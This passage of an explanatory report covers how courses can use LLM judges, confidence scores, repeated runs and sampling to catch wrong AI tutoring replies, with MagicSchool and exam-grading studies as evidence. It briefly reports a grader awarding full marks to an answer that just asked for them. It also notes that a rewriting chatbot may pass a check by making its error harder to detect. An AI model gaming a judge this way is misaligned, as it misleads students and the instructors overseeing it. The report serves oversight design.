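Reading a sixth of the answers uncovered 9 of the 12 large errors, although with so few errors the true share could be from about 47% to 91%. But the researchers had trained the automated grader and adjusted its confidence using 796 other answers from the same exam, which the teacher had already graded. At the EPFL instructor's pace, labelling that many tutoring replies would take about 70 hours, longer than reading every reply on the calculus forum.

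High confidence doesn't guarantee a correct mark either. Before Raikote and colleagues had sufficiently adapted the grader to the course, it gave full marks, with maximum confidence, to an answer that simply asked for full marks.

A general-purpose judge may report high confidence without good reason. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested accepting GPT-4's verdicts only when its stated confidence was at least 85%, hoping that people would agree with 85% of them. On two of the four datasets, agreement never reached that level. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes accepting a cheap judge's high-confidence verdicts and passing the rest to a stronger judge. But on prose without a reference answer, every LLM judge it tested reported high confidence while doing little better than chance. Most new forum questions also lack a reference answer, so a course has to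 test confidence on its own labelled answers before relying on it.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an automated judge that searches the web when it is uncertain, judges the answer again, and flags it for a person if it is still uncertain. The method is designed to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. On a course forum, the system could search the lecture notes instead, which might settle questions about the course's definitions and conventions.

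#### Evidence from exams

Grading handwritten exams is a different task from evaluating tutoring answers, but it shows how much work confidence checks leave for people. In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica, 2025), GPT-5 graded the work of 342 students at ETH Zurich. A statistical model predicted each student's mark on each part from the part's difficulty and the student's other results. A person would grade any part where GPT-5's mark was too far from the prediction.

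With a loose limit, GPT-5 graded 81% of the items alone, and its marks explained about 89% of the variation in the teaching assistants' marks. Stricter settings raised the explained variation to 95%, but people had to grade about 70% of the items. This method needs many students to answer the same questions, so it wouldn't work on a forum where every question is new.

In newer work, the judge also flags work that a person should review. Kortemeyer (2026), in *What a difference two years make*, had GPT-6 Astra grade 252 handwritten thermodynamics exams and recommend parts for human review, for example because the writing was illegible or the student had given two conflicting answers. The model recommended review for more than a third of the grading decisions and no review for the other 62.8%. On the decisions it did not flag, its totals followed the teaching assistants' even more closely than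 on the whole exam (R² of 0.98 against 0.94, where 1 means an exact linear relationship).

#### Disagreement and question type

Judging each answer several times and looking for disagreement can also find doubtful cases, but it can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time. In an earlier study of the same thermodynamics exams, a model graded each exam ten times, and the researchers set aside exams with inconsistent scores. Agreement with the teaching assistants on the remaining exams barely improved (R² rose from 0.46 to 0.49). One reason was that the software converted the handwriting to text before grading, so if it misread a line, all ten runs graded the same misreading and gave consistent but wrong scores. Kortemeyer therefore warns against treating repeatability as evidence of correctness. Adding judges from other companies helps less than one might expect, because different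 models make many of the same mistakes.

A course can also use the type of question, instead of the judge, to choose which answers an instructor reads. On the calculus forum, the chatbot often gave the wrong kind of help when students wanted a hint or a check of their work. These two types made up a third of the test questions, so in a semester with 569 questions an instructor would read about 190 replies, which would take 16 hours. This approach depends on identifying the type correctly, which is easiest if students choose it from a menu. It would catch many replies that are correct but unhelpful, which a correctness judge is not designed to flag.

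#### Checking the answers that passed

However instructors choose which answers to read, they also need to check a random sample of those the judge passed. Otherwise, nobody will find the errors it misses, and its catch rate will appear to be 100%.

*Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) examined 1,898 exam parts that an AI had graded. The AI reported high confidence in 1,724 of its marks and did not flag them for review, but 87 of these (5%) were more than a point away from the official mark.

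In the running example, 3.6% of the 8,400 passed answers are wrong. An instructor who read 100 of the passed answers, in just under nine hours, would expect to find three or four errors. Finding none would be reassuring, but up to about 3% of the 8,400, or some 250, could still be wrong.

These checks can also improve the estimate of the overall error rate. Suppose instructors read 100 random flagged answers and 100 random passed ones, and find that 44% of the flagged answers and 3.6% of the passed ones are wrong. They multiply each share by the size of its group and add the results. The total is again about 1,000 wrong answers, with a margin of 3.4 percentage points, slightly better than the best result from 200 labels chosen at random from all answers. The instructors also see about 48 of the chatbot's mistakes instead of 20. Averaging the 200 labels would overestimate the error rate, because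 flagged answers make up half of the sample but only 16% of the forum.

### Cutting false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool's 21 evaluators each check for one kind of failure, such as a mathematical error, a reply that gives away too much, or one that is too hard for the student's grade. They send suspicious replies to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change. The evaluators do not block replies.

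Most of the evaluators' flags were not useful. Over six months, the evaluators ran 2.5 million evaluations and failed about 140,000 replies. The team had a second LLM judge check these failures, and it confirmed only 6% of them. The second judge could be wrong, but the team also examined the flags raised on a separate set of synthetic test cases, and nearly all of those were false alarms.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes:

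- Repeated runs. For most evaluators, the judge examines a reply up to three, four or five times, and flags it only if every run fails it. It stops at the first pass, so most replies need only one run.
- A judge model for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was often best for tone, writing and teaching, and GPT-5.4 for mathematics and structure.
- Softer rubrics. Depending on the evaluator, the new wording passes replies when the failure is debatable or affects only a small part, or asks for a verdict on the whole reply instead of failing it for any item on a checklist.

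The evaluator for excessive praise, for example, used to fail any answer with three phrases of praise close together. The softened rubric fails an answer only if it has at least five and the praise clearly crowds out the educational content.

The team measured the effect on 2,482 synthetic test cases.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

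Analysts would now have to read two flags to find one real failure, down from about 170. The two precision figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier flags but checked all of the later ones by hand. The team also chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases, so results on new replies may be worse. The improvement was also uneven, as all 20 remaining flags from the completeness evaluator were false alarms.

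The paper doesn't measure how much each change contributed, but the team's records suggest that the rubrics mattered most. For three evaluators, going from one run to three reduced flags by about 40% on average. If each run had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, requiring three fails would have removed 99% of the false alarms. The much smaller effect suggests that a judge that wrongly fails a reply once tends to fail it again.

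Failing a reply only when all three runs fail it also lets more real errors pass. If a judge catches 70% of wrong answers in a single run and its runs are independent, all three runs will fail only 34% of them. In practice the loss should be smaller, as the gain was, because the runs are not fully independent.

#### What the severe test cases can't show

The team wrote 570 replies with severe failures to check that the evaluators could still catch them. In one case, a student mentions wanting to hurt themselves and the chatbot comments only on the essay. The evaluators caught all 570 after the changes, whereas before, each had caught between 73% and 100% of its own cases.

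With the softened rubrics, the evaluators still caught obvious failures. The test didn't measure how well they catch subtle ones, because the team had removed every borderline case. The team also kept a case only if several LLM judges agreed that it was a failure. This probably excluded mistakes that LLM judges tend to overlook, which made a perfect score easier to achieve.

The missing cases matter most for a calculus course. The EPFL chatbot's errors were usually subtle, and an evaluator told to pass anything debatable or confined to one line might well pass a reply that calls an infimum a minimum. To measure how often this happens, a course would need a second test set of real wrong replies found by instructors, including those the evaluator had missed. Some evaluators were also tested on few severe cases. An evaluator that caught all 12 could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%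 on similar cases.

MagicSchool can miss some failures and still find faults in its product, because its analysts look for patterns and a fault will usually produce more than one bad reply. On a course forum, however, each wrong answer may mislead the student who asked. Rohlfs and colleagues say that the rule requiring every run to fail would be unsuitable for a system that decides what users see.

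### When should an instructor step in?

The replies students see depend on how many the instructor reads and when. The table compares several workflows using the example of 10,000 replies, 1,000 of them wrong. It assumes that the instructor takes just over five minutes per reply and spots every error, which is optimistic.

| Workflow | Instructor hours | Wrong replies that reach students | Corrected afterwards |
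|---|---|---|---|
| Review every reply before posting | 875 | 0 | – |
| Hold flagged replies for review, post the rest | 140 | 300 | 0 |
| Hold flagged replies, and check 200 of the rest | 158 | 300 | About 7 |
| Post everything, review all within a day | 875 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Post everything, review flagged replies within a day | 140 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Post everything, check 200 at random | 18 | 1,000 | About 20 |

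Reviewing answers before they are posted protects students best. Van Mullem and colleagues have built this step into Dodona, their course's online platform, where a language model drafts an answer and an educator edits it before the student sees it. They have not yet studied how this affects accuracy and response times. Students have to wait for the review, and a correct answer may be of little use if it arrives after the deadline. On the calculus forum, questions peaked near homework and quiz deadlines, and many came at weekends, when instructors were less available.

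Reviewing answers within a day of posting, as on the EPFL forum, takes the instructor just as long but gives students an answer immediately. A bad reply is then visible for up to a day and may mislead several people, since other students can read the forum too. Deleting it doesn't help those who have already read it, because they may never notice that it has gone. A visible correction is safer, ideally with a notification to the student who asked.

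Holding only the flagged replies is a compromise. In the example, it takes 140 hours of work and stops 700 of the 1,000 wrong replies from reaching students, while 84% of all replies still appear at once. The 900 students whose good replies are held gain nothing from the wait. The other 300 wrong replies appear immediately, and students may trust them more if they know the course checks replies automatically. A label such as "not yet reviewed by an instructor" would be more accurate than one saying that a reply had passed a check.

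A course could have the chatbot rewrite a flagged reply until the judge passes it, instead of holding the reply. This saves time but makes the errors the judge misses more important, because a rewrite can pass either by fixing the error or by making it harder for the judge to detect. Instructors would have to check a sample of the final versions to find out which was happening. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), which develops an automated reviewer for feedback to students, recommends treating such a reviewer as a safeguard, not a guarantee, and calls for regular human audits and clear rules about when a person takes over.

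Sampling alone helps very few of the students who receive wrong answers. In 18 hours, an instructor can estimate the chatbot's error rate to within about four percentage points, but about 980 of the 1,000 wrong replies stay on the forum. Sampling alone is a reasonable way to monitor a chatbot that has already proved reliable, or to compare two versions of one, but it is a poor way to supervise a new chatbot.

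The best workflow also depends on the size of the course. If a course produces 569 replies in a semester, an instructor can read them all in about 50 hours, so there is little reason to use a judge to choose which ones to skip. The judge can still help set the reading order on busy days. If 27 questions arrive on a Sunday before a deadline, the instructor can read the four or five flagged replies first and the rest on Monday.
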